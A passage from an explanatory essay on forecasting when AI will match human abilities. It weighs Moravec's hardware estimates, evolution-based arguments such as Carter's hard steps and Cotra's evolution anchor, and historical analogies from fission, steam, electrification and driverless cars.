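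The 1997 forecast did much better. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second, a measure that counts one 16-bit operation as 16. At that rate, $1,000 bought 88 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 175 trillion 8-bit ones. Moravec's target was 100 trillion instructions a second. Adjusting his $1,000 for inflation would roughly double both chip figures. However, these are peak speeds for the chip alone, and simple arithmetic on short numbers is less versatile than the instructions he counted.

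Moravec also estimated that a brain holds 100 terabytes (100 million megabytes) and expected memory to keep pace with speed, but it has not. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes and cost about $26,000 in 2025, so 100 terabytes' worth of them would cost about $32 million. Slower memory is far cheaper, but it leaves the chip idle much of the time while data loads.

Moravec's 1999 *Scientific American* article, *Rise of the Robots*, predicted that robots would rival people decades after the necessary hardware arrived. Critics have sometimes given his forecasts earlier dates than he did. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) includes an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec himself says he calculated in the 1980s that the hardware would be affordable in 2020 or 2030.

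### Fast computers without the right program

John McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser and had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, doubted that speed was the main obstacle. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. He thought the computers of 1976 could reach it with good enough programs, but he accepted that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase.

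McCarthy also argued that if Moravec knew a brute-force method for vision, he could have shown it working slowly on a single picture. By Moravec's figures, a computer of the time would need 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to process one image as fully as a person does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

Faster computers help researchers find a working program, although the objection is right that a slow computer only makes such a program run slowly. Moravec's vision program took several minutes per image, so he often waited hours to learn whether a change had helped, and he left many ideas untried. Training a neural network automates much of this search, which is one reason it takes so much computing.

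Later experience has persuaded some researchers that Moravec was right. *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes Samuel Albanie, who spent months designing specialised vision systems until a simpler one, trained with far more computing power, outperformed them in early 2021. The blogger who quotes him replies that computing power is necessary but not sufficient.

Moravec's own figures support that reply. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first thirty years. OpenAI used about three times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the computing used to train leading models has since grown about 10,000-fold. If 10²³ operations were enough with any reasonable method, GPT-3 should have been as capable as an adult. It was not, so either the brain does far more computing than Moravec estimated, or it gets more from each operation, perhaps because evolution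 has already built in some of what a model has to learn.

Robots show the same gap between hardware and ability. In 2000 Moravec expected that by about 2010 robots with 5,000 MIPS, roughly a lizard's brainpower, would do almost any simple chore. He expected later robots to match mice, then monkeys and finally people, as their computers became faster. By 2010 ordinary personal computers were faster than 5,000 MIPS, but nobody sold a robot that could do almost any simple chore.

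AI has not developed in that order. Animals could find their way through cluttered surroundings hundreds of millions of years before any of them used language, whereas AI was writing passable prose by 2020, when no robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar room. On the evolutionary timeline, AI's prose in 2020 put it close to people, but its physical skills put it before lizards, whose reptile ancestors appeared about 300 million years ago. At ten million years of evolution to one year of computing, those two positions are thirty years apart.

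## What evolution's long search says about difficulty

Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that physical skills would be the hard part of AI, because evolution had spent far longer on sensing and moving than on the abilities that came later. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing is only about 5,000 years old. He concluded that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move around well enough to survive and reproduce.

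AI's record partly supports him, since AI mastered language and much of mathematics before any household robot could do chores reliably. Moravec noticed the same pattern in the 1980s, and people now call it Moravec's paradox.

But Brooks thought reasoning would come easily only after a machine could sense and act in the world. Language models learned to write and do mathematics without that ability. They learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have copied some results of evolution's long search without repeating the search. AI has also only partly reversed evolution's order. Eyes evolved long before language, and neural networks could label photographs in 2012, years before they could write passable prose.

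### What the long timetable measures

By Brooks's dates, 84% of the history of life had passed before the first vertebrates appeared. Most of that time went to the evolution of cells, photosynthesis and simple bodies rather than eyes and legs. It is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to build an intelligent machine, since a computer doesn't need cell chemistry. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that engineers with electric power don't need to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy, though evolving them may have been much of natural selection's work.

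Flight is a useful check on inferring a technology's difficulty from how long evolution took to produce it. Life existed for more than three billion years before any animal flew, but people took 104 years to get from Cayley's sketch to the Wright Flyer. People have also had wheels for thousands of years, though no animal has evolved them.

Evolution took so long to produce intelligence partly because it was not directed toward it. Larger brains have the drawbacks that Kokotajlo described, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of natural selection also acts on other traits, such as immune defenses and parasites' ways of evading them.

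Evolution also works without foresight. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse, even if a large change would improve it. Shulman and Bostrom note that an engineer could avoid such waste, for example by selecting programs directly for intelligence with increasingly difficult tests.

These points show that a long search doesn't prove a problem is hard, but they don't show that the problem is easy. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers go further, arguing that if a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should manage it too, probably before long. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people achieved it. His argument depends on evolution not having needed extraordinary luck.

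### Flight evolved four times, human-level intelligence once

Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight separately, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved only once. Flight therefore cannot depend on an extremely rare accident, but human-level intelligence might, which is a reason to think that intelligence is harder than flight.

The comparison is not quite fair, though. Insects were the only flying animals for roughly 100 million years before pterosaurs appeared, so during that time flight had evolved only once. Our species is only about 300,000 years old. It also dominates the niche another tool-using species would need, and may have helped drive close relatives such as the Neanderthals to extinction. The first species able to ask the question would therefore usually find itself alone, even if intelligence evolves fairly easily.

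Our own existence is little evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Shulman and Bostrom describe two extremes. In one, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and in the other, on one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, every evolved observer will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, because the planets where it didn't evolve have no observers. This is an *observer selection effect*. By Bayes' rule, a finding that is certain in both cases doesn't change the odds between them.

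Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. In one thought experiment, a coin toss decides whether 10 or 1,000 people wake up in separate rooms, and you are one of them. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists, so waking up gives you no reason to favour either result. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you favour possibilities that contain more observers, so you should consider the group of 1,000 a hundred times as likely as the group of 10.

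The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers. For the two extremes above, it favours the easy case by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh anything biologists could discover. Some people object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves should be certain that they live in one. These problems weaken any forecast that depends on the assumption, so the biological evidence still matters.

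### What crows and octopuses add

Abilities that evolved outside the human line avoid much of the selection effect, since people could have existed whether or not octopuses were clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools.

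The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Once animals had simple nervous systems, learning and tool use evidently could evolve without extraordinary luck.

Intelligence might have needed luck earlier, however. The common ancestor already had neurons, and perhaps other features that made later intelligence possible. A shared inheritance can make something look easier to evolve than it was. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages with very different designs, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. The dispute over whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first matters because it bears on whether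 neurons evolved twice. If they did, they are less likely to have been a rare accident.

Evolution might also have needed luck later, to get from a crow's abilities to a person's. Shulman and Bostrom draw a comparison with chess programs, which beat people at chess using methods that do not easily extend to other tasks. The brains of crows and octopuses may have similar limits. Still, nearly every ability behind human technology, including tool use, abstraction and teaching the young, exists to some degree in other species, as Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) point out in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*.

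### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to estimate how likely intelligent life is to evolve from the time it took on Earth. Intelligence had appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. This seemed a coincidence to Carter, because he assumed that the evolution of life has nothing to do with the ageing of stars. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should be living on a younger planet. If it usually takes much longer, then on nearly every planet the star dies before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late. Carter preferred the second explanation, which implies that intelligent life is very rare.

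He proposed that evolution had to pass one or more *hard steps*, each of which would on average take longer than the time available. The chance of completing one such step is roughly proportional to the time t, so the chance of completing n of them in order is proportional to tⁿ. If a planet stays habitable for a time T, the share of successful planets that finish by time t is

(t/T)ⁿ

More recent models suggest the Earth will become uninhabitable long before the Sun dies. If life has about 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion, intelligence appeared after 80% of the available time. The table applies the formula to those figures. On average, planets that complete all the hard steps have evenly spaced steps, with as much time left after the last step as between steps.

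| Number of hard steps | Average gap between steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 billion years | 64% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41% |
| 7 | 0.7 billion years | 21% |
| 20 | 0.3 billion years | 1% |

The Earth's history fits a few hard steps well, but not dozens. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step is likely to have happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This leaves open whether there was one, and Carter's original candidates included a final breakthrough in the brain.

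The model also implies that the time evolution spent on a hard step is almost no evidence of how hard the step was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with five locks that take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick by trial and error. Each person has one hour to open all five, and we hear only about those who succeed. In Hanson's example of a success, the three hardest locks took between 15 and 19 minutes each. Even a lock that normally took a million years to pick would take a similar time in the rare cases where someone succeeded.

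### Were there any hard steps?

Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These came on average 0.84 billion years apart, close to the 0.92 billion the model predicts for five steps. Each also appears to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking they were improbable.

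An event may also seem unique because other instances of it left no trace. Biologists long believed that plants and algae owed their photosynthesis to a single event more than a billion years ago, when a cell took in a bacterium and kept it. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three such species, and if these had died out in the distant past, nobody would know that it had happened twice.

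The first success can also prevent another. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, so life could not easily start again even if it had started easily the first time.

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. In their account, complex cells, animals and humans each needed conditions that the early Earth did not have, such as enough oxygen, and those conditions took billions of years to develop. Life and the planet changed together, so the timing of human evolution is no coincidence. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's argument and don't claim to have refuted it.

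If they are right, much of the long delay before humans evolved was a wait for suitable conditions and is weak evidence of how hard it is to design a mind. But even if Carter was right, his result may matter little for AI, because four of the five candidate steps concern cells and bodies, which AI developers don't have to build. The possible hard steps that should worry them are the origin of neurons and whatever separates people from other apes.

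### Evolution as a computing budget

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) measures evolution's search in computation rather than years. The report estimates in several ways how many operations it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods. One estimate, the *evolution anchor*, adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons.

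Cotra used the nematode, a tiny worm, to represent the average animal. About 10²¹ nematodes are alive at any time, and Cotra assumed that each performs 10,000 operations a second. Neurons have existed for roughly 600 million years, or about 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

Including larger brains adds little to the total. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the brains of all the people alive today perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a second, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵, and there were no people for most of the 600 million years.

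This total is best treated as an upper bound. Developers who could repeat evolution's whole search would have good reason to expect it to work, and they should be able to succeed with less computation. Cotra notes that animal populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy test of an animal's abilities. Shulman and Bostrom had earlier done a similar calculation based mainly on insects, and thought that avoiding evolution's waste might reduce the total by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

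Because these savings are so uncertain, the bound is a poor guide to how much computing AI will need. A reduction of 10 orders of magnitude would leave 10³¹ operations, thousands of times more than today's leading models use, while a reduction of 25 would leave 10¹⁶, far less than OpenAI used for GPT-3. The full 10⁴¹ is about 30 trillion times what leading models use. If AI chips keep doubling in performance per dollar every 1.7 years and spending stays constant, closing that gap would take 76 years. According to the blog Cold Takes, even such extreme amounts should become affordable this century if AI models keep growing and becoming more efficient at the rates Cotra estimated.

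### Is it really an upper bound?

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, objects that Cotra counts the computing needed to simulate animals' neurons but not their environment. A simulated animal also needs something to see, eat and run away from. One commenter replied that even 40% of Cotra's computing budget would cover a good graphics card for every 10-metre square of the Earth's surface. But giving each worm its own graphics card would multiply the computing required by about ten million. How much computing the environment would add depends on how detailed a world intelligence needs in order to evolve, which nobody knows.

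In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected this and other criticisms and added their own estimates. They started from all the sunlight that reached the Earth and calculated how much computing its energy could support.

| Method | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Cotra's count of nervous systems | 10⁴¹ |
| Sunlight, used as efficiently as the human body uses energy | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
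| Sunlight, used as efficiently as the human brain uses energy | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Sunlight, used at the theoretical limit of efficiency | 10⁴⁵ |
| Cotra's count, adjusted for the observer selection effect | up to 10⁴⁷ |
| Simulation of every molecule on Earth | 10⁶⁰ |

The estimates based on the body and the brain are close to Cotra's, which is reassuring because they use different evidence, but they don't account for the selection effect. If the Earth was unusually lucky, developers who simulated its history once would probably fail and might have to simulate many planets to succeed. The 10⁴¹ figure is therefore an upper bound only if evolution did not need much luck.

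Ahuja and Schmidt also list an objection from Jennifer Lin that they could not quantify. Evolution worked with genes and cells that could produce a human brain. Developers would need to choose a set of possible programs that includes an intelligent one and that a computer can search efficiently, and nobody knows how to do that. Without such a set, 10⁴¹ operations might produce nothing useful.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that the total is meaningless because most of it comes from worms, and what individual worms compute has no bearing on how humans evolved. The post takes this as a sign that Cotra's whole method was unsound. Counting irrelevant worms makes an upper bound looser but doesn't invalidate it. But Cotra also gave the evolution anchor a 10% weight as an estimate of what AI would need, and the complaint is fair for that use.

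That weight had little effect on Cotra's central forecast, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible one would barely have changed the result. The largest error was about how fast algorithms improve. Cotra expected them to make each unit of computing about 30% more effective a year, but they made it about three times as effective a year.

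## Fission, steam, electricity and driverless cars

Technologies have matured at very different speeds. Physicists exploded the first nuclear bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission, while engineers were still making major improvements to steam power 172 years after steam engines began pumping water out of coal mines. People use both histories, along with those of electricity and driverless cars, to argue about how quickly AI will develop.

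| Source case | Start point | Later milestone | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Discovery, December 1938 | First reactor, December 1942 | 4 years |
| Fission | Discovery, December 1938 | First bomb test, July 1945 | 6.6 years |
| Steam | Pumping engines, 1712 | Watt's condenser, 1769 | 57 years |
| Steam | Pumping engines, 1712 | Ocean steamers, about 1838 | 126 years |
| Steam | Pumping engines, 1712 | Steam turbine, 1884 | 172 years |
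| Electricity | First factory motor, 1883 | 78% of US factory drive, 1929 | 46 years |
| Driverless cars | Drive on a German motorway, 1987 | Public pilot with nobody at the wheel, 2017 | 30 years |

### Fission: from discovery to bomb in under seven years

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nuclei had split. Each split, or fission, releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor on 2 December 1942, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945.

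Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for stricter control of AI, compared this history with AI in a 2024 interview with The Guardian. He said the 1942 reactor alarmed leading physicists because it removed the biggest remaining obstacle to a bomb, so they knew one was only a few years away. He sees AI that can pass for a person in conversation as a similar warning that uncontrollable AI may be close.

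Tegmark gave no date. Adding the 31 months between the reactor and the bomb test to ChatGPT's release date in November 2022 gives the middle of 2025, which was too early. The reactor was also less decisive than he suggests. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium, which does not come from a reactor, and most of the project's money went to huge factories to produce enough uranium and plutonium.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses an earlier part of the story in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, within about a day of Ernest Rutherford's public dismissal of atomic power. Russell expects human-level AI to need several conceptual breakthroughs, and he cites Szilard's idea to show that a breakthrough can come at any time, regardless of what experts believe.

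Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but didn't know which element could sustain it, and he spent years searching without success. In December 1938, just as Hahn and Strassmann were making their discovery, he told the British Admiralty that his patent on the idea was no longer worth keeping. The bomb came 12 years after his idea and 49 years after the discovery of radioactivity in 1896.

After 1938 the work went quickly partly because theory told physicists what they had to achieve. Suppose each fission causes *k* further fissions on average. After *n* generations, a single fission has grown to

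N = kⁿ

fissions in that generation. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if *k* is above 1, it grows. Fermi's first large test pile, in 1941, had a *k* of about 0.87, so his team knew how far they had to go and could check whether purer graphite and uranium helped. The Chicago reactor reached 1.0006. If *k* is 2, as it roughly is in a bomb, about 81 generations are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235, and they take less than a millionth of a second.

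AI developers have no such number. The closest equivalent would be a measure of how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. If the effect were strong enough, AI research would accelerate without further human effort, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure it or on what value would be enough. A forecaster who believes, as Tegmark does, that AI is close to such a threshold therefore cannot check this as Fermi could.

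A government at war also paid for whatever the work required. The American project cost about $2 billion in the dollars of the time and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. German physicists knew the same basic physics and began work in 1939, but they had far fewer resources and still had no working reactor when the war ended.

Good theory and government money don't guarantee that a technology will mature quickly. Physicists understood by 1939 how the fusion of light nuclei powers the stars, and the United States tested a fusion bomb in 1952. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions that a fusion power station would have to meet. Governments have paid for research ever since, yet no power station runs on fusion. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, an essay of 8 November 2026, Brooks says he thinks practical fusion power is increasingly likely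 within ten to twenty years, which would be more than 80 years after Lawson's calculation. Someone who chooses fission as a source case for AI should explain why AI resembles fission more than fusion.

### Steam: two centuries of new uses

Nuclear power stations use their heat to boil water and drive steam turbines, so they still depend on a technology that began in 1712. Brooks uses the history of steam to argue that technologies take decades to become practical and that each eventually stops producing major advances.

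The engines of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it with a spray of water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down. Because the cylinder had to heat up again for every stroke, these engines wasted most of their coal. They were useful mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, which let the cylinder stay hot and cut coal use by more than half. Later versions could turn machinery, so a weaving factory no longer had to stand beside a fast river.

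By about 1838, engines were efficient enough for a ship to carry all the coal it needed to cross an ocean and still have room for a profitable cargo. The steam turbine of 1884 let power stations burn coal in one place and supply electricity to a wide area. Then steam stopped spreading to new uses. Steam cars lost to petrol cars, and steam engines did not suit aeroplanes or rockets. Brooks dates the end of steam's expansion to about 1900.

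He expects something similar to happen to neural networks and *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Both are succeeding at one task after another, but he thinks they may reach their limits, and says nobody knows when. He wants researchers to work on replacements now, because he believes all new technologies need decades of sustained effort before they are practical.

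The word "all" is too strong. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and within a few months surgeons were using them to find bullets and broken bones. Physicists built the first working reactor four years after the discovery of fission. Brooks could reply that Röntgen used a type of glass tube that physicists had been developing for decades, and that fission depended on forty years of research into radioactivity. But if every earlier discovery counts towards the total, no technology could be quick, and the claim is useless for forecasting.

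Steam is also an odd example of a technology that took decades to become practical, because mine owners were already paying for steam engines in 1712. The 57 years from then until Watt's patent show how long a major improvement took.

Even if the rule is right, AI may already have had the decades of development it needs, since Brooks himself counts about 80 years of work on machine learning. As with his comparison to rockets, the rule implies a long wait only if present methods cannot reach human-level AI, and the history of steam is not enough to determine whether they can.

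His other claim, that steam eventually stopped producing advances, is true but little help in predicting dates. People kept finding new uses for steam for almost 190 years. If neural networks followed the same pattern, counting from AlexNet in 2012, new uses would keep appearing until about 2200. The turbine came 172 years after the first pumping engines, so an observer who thought in 1880 that steam was nearly finished would have failed to foresee one of its most important forms.

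Engineers do know how far steam can go in one respect. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that no heat engine can turn more than a certain share of its heat into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. For steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 30 °C, the maximum efficiency is about 65%. The engines of 1712 were less than 1% efficient, and the best steam power stations today reach about 45%, so at those temperatures efficiency can rise by less than a factor of 1.5. Nobody has a similar formula for intelligence. Carnot's came 112 years after the first engines, and for most of that time engineers improved the engines by trial and error. AI developers now work in much the same way, which makes their progress hard to forecast but doesn't mean it will be slow.

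### Electricity: forty years before the factories changed

Steam was slow to affect the economy as well as slow to improve. It took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity statistics, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*. The IMF (2025) explains that businesses had to reorganise before they got the full benefit, and that steam-powered sectors were at first a small part of the economy. For example, if a new machine doubles the productivity of sectors that produce 3% of a country's output, total output rises by only 3%, and if that takes twenty years, the gain is about 0.15% a year.

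Electricity is the best-known example of such a delay because of a paper by the economic historian Paul David, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!), the light bulb was about twenty years old by then, but only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines.

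*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system those motors replaced. A steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory. A large plant might have thousands of feet of shafts and belts, and thousands of oilers that workers had to fill every day.

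Factories probably began to use electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison started selling electric power. At first most owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way. A factory with such a motor could use power from a distant river, but the work inside stayed the same. By the late 1890s some manufacturers were giving each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Later they put a motor on every machine.

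Only this last arrangement made the shafts unnecessary. Manufacturers could then place machines in the order the work flowed, use lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one section for repairs while the rest kept running. They usually needed a new factory to get these benefits.

Devine reports that electricity had overtaken steam by 1920 and supplied about 78% of the power for driving machinery by 1929. Output per hour of work in American manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital, which had halved since 1879, rose by half in the 1920s. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright attribute this change to factories designed around electricity, which needed less capital and made workers more productive in many industries at once. But in his 1990 paper, David linked only about half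 of the acceleration in productivity growth to the spread of electric motors.

The delay was mostly reasonable. Steam was still cheaper than electricity for large factories in the early 1890s, and it made no sense to demolish a working plant. Architects and engineers had to learn how to design electric factories, and they could learn only as fast as companies built them. Electricity from power companies also became much cheaper during the First World War. David (2000) generalises from this history in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, arguing that a technology with many uses needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and laws, which typically take decades to put in place.

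David was right that computers would eventually raise productivity, but a date based on his comparison would have been about fifteen years too late. In 1990 he noted that the microprocessor was then about as old as the first power stations had been in 1900. If the two histories had stayed 90 years apart, the productivity boom of 1919–1929 would have recurred in 2009–2019. Instead, it came between about 1995 and 2004, when output per hour in the United States grew by nearly 3% a year, and productivity growth was weak in the 2010s.

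David also warned against taking the comparison too literally. A company eventually has to replace machines that wear out, but it can keep its old records and procedures indefinitely. In that respect, computers might spread through a business more slowly than motors did.

### Driverless cars: a long time between a demonstration and a service

The delay with electric motors came after they already worked, whereas driverless cars have taken decades partly because it is so difficult to make them work reliably. In the essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (1 August 2026), Brooks uses driverless cars to explain why people expect new technologies too early.

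Brooks thinks a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer, as with neural networks, which he says took about sixty. Public excitement can grow within months. Well-engineered software needs twenty years or more to reach mass use, and hardware needs longer. Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of large-scale use. He thinks bad predictions come from confusing these time scales, for example when people see a research result and expect it to change the economy within a few years.

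In 1987 Brooks attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich, the work of the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns. In 2007 a race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, convinced many people that such cars could be practical. Brooks took his first ride in one on 5 April 2012, with a person in the driver's seat who did not touch the controls. He recalls in *No front seat occupants; adventures in autonomous ride services* that people then thought cars without steering wheels would arrive very soon.

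The car belonged to the Google project that became Waymo. Five years later, Waymo announced that it would carry members of the public in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, according to Robohub's *Waymo deploys with no human safety driver oversight* (2017). By 2025 it served five major American cities and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks says it may operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still very few compared with the number of other cars in the city.

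Motorway driving shows how little an early demonstration can reveal about when a technology will be ready for public use. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that motorways are in many ways simpler than city streets because a car rarely meets pedestrians, cyclists or complicated junctions. Dickmanns's car could drive on a motorway in 1987 and Google's could in 2012, but Waymo did not offer driverless motorway trips to the public until late 2025. In May 2026 it pulled back from them after several safety incidents.

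A demonstration needs to succeed once, whereas a service must almost never fail. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same death rate *r* per mile, its chance of driving *m* miles without a death would be

e^(−rm)

To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe, a company would have to drive far enough without a death to bring this chance down to 5%. That takes ln(20)/r, or about 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this calculation for RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and found that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025.

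This part of the delay should apply to AI wherever mistakes are dangerous and hard to catch in time, as in surgery or controlling a power grid, and much less where someone can check the work before using it. OpenAI's agents could propose any number of faulty proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations without hurting anyone, and a computer could check the final one. Driverless cars are therefore a poor analogy for AI in mathematics or programming, and a better one for AI that acts in the physical world without supervision.

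The end point is also in dispute. Brooks points out that Waymo employs people who can send instructions when a car can't handle a situation, and that gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI work, doesn't consider the problem solved either. In an interview quoted in Strange Cosmos' *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, he dates the start to the 1980s and says it will end when people no longer need a driving licence. By his definition, the interval is about 40 years so far.

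### Is AI a "normal technology"?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on the histories of both electricity and driverless cars in an influential 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect that AI, like electricity, will transform the economy, but that this will take decades. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread as other powerful technologies have, with people and institutions deciding how to use it.

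They divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model, and companies turn it into products. Individuals then learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In an interview with O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Narayanan says this last stage takes the longest and gives factory electrification as an example. Each stage has its own causes of delay, and better models remove only some of them. For driverless cars, the delay came in turning a method into a product. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better software. Each round could expand those conditions only as far as was safe, so the process took over two decades. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by a similar process, because losing a practice game does no harm.

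In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep improving rapidly. They stress that they are not predicting a halt in capabilities. Whether a new model disappoints or impresses is therefore not evidence for or against their view.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, takes the opposing view. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals and courts, which mostly still use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about people. The group replies that the boldest users will set the pace. Doctors did not wait for their hospitals to approve a system, and 76% of those in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group thinks this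 happened because language models are so general, and in some ways so much like people, that lawyers can consult one as easily as they would consult a paralegal.

The group also doubts that driving shows a natural limit on how fast a machine can learn. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group attributes driverless cars' slow progress to their need for far more data, a need future AI may not share. The comparison slightly overstates how quickly teenagers learn, because they have already spent sixteen years learning to see and move around and society tolerates a high accident rate among new drivers, but it does show that learning to drive need not take decades.

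Narayanan and Kapoor answer that figures like these measure who has tried AI, but what matters is how much people use it and for what. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but many use it for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason through problems in steps, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day.

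Recent figures support both sides, depending on the measure. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with Brooks's rule that software takes twenty years or more to reach mass use. But Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that only a quarter of US businesses use AI, although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Gallup found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown.

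The share of factory power that came from electric motors shows how much of the work electricity did. The closer match for AI is the share of working hours in which people use it, since the share of businesses using AI includes firms that barely use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric motors supplied under 5% of factory power in 1899, sixteen years after their first use in a factory. AI reached a roughly similar share within two years of ChatGPT's release. By this measure, AI had hardly begun to change work in 2024, but it was spreading several times as fast as electric motors had.

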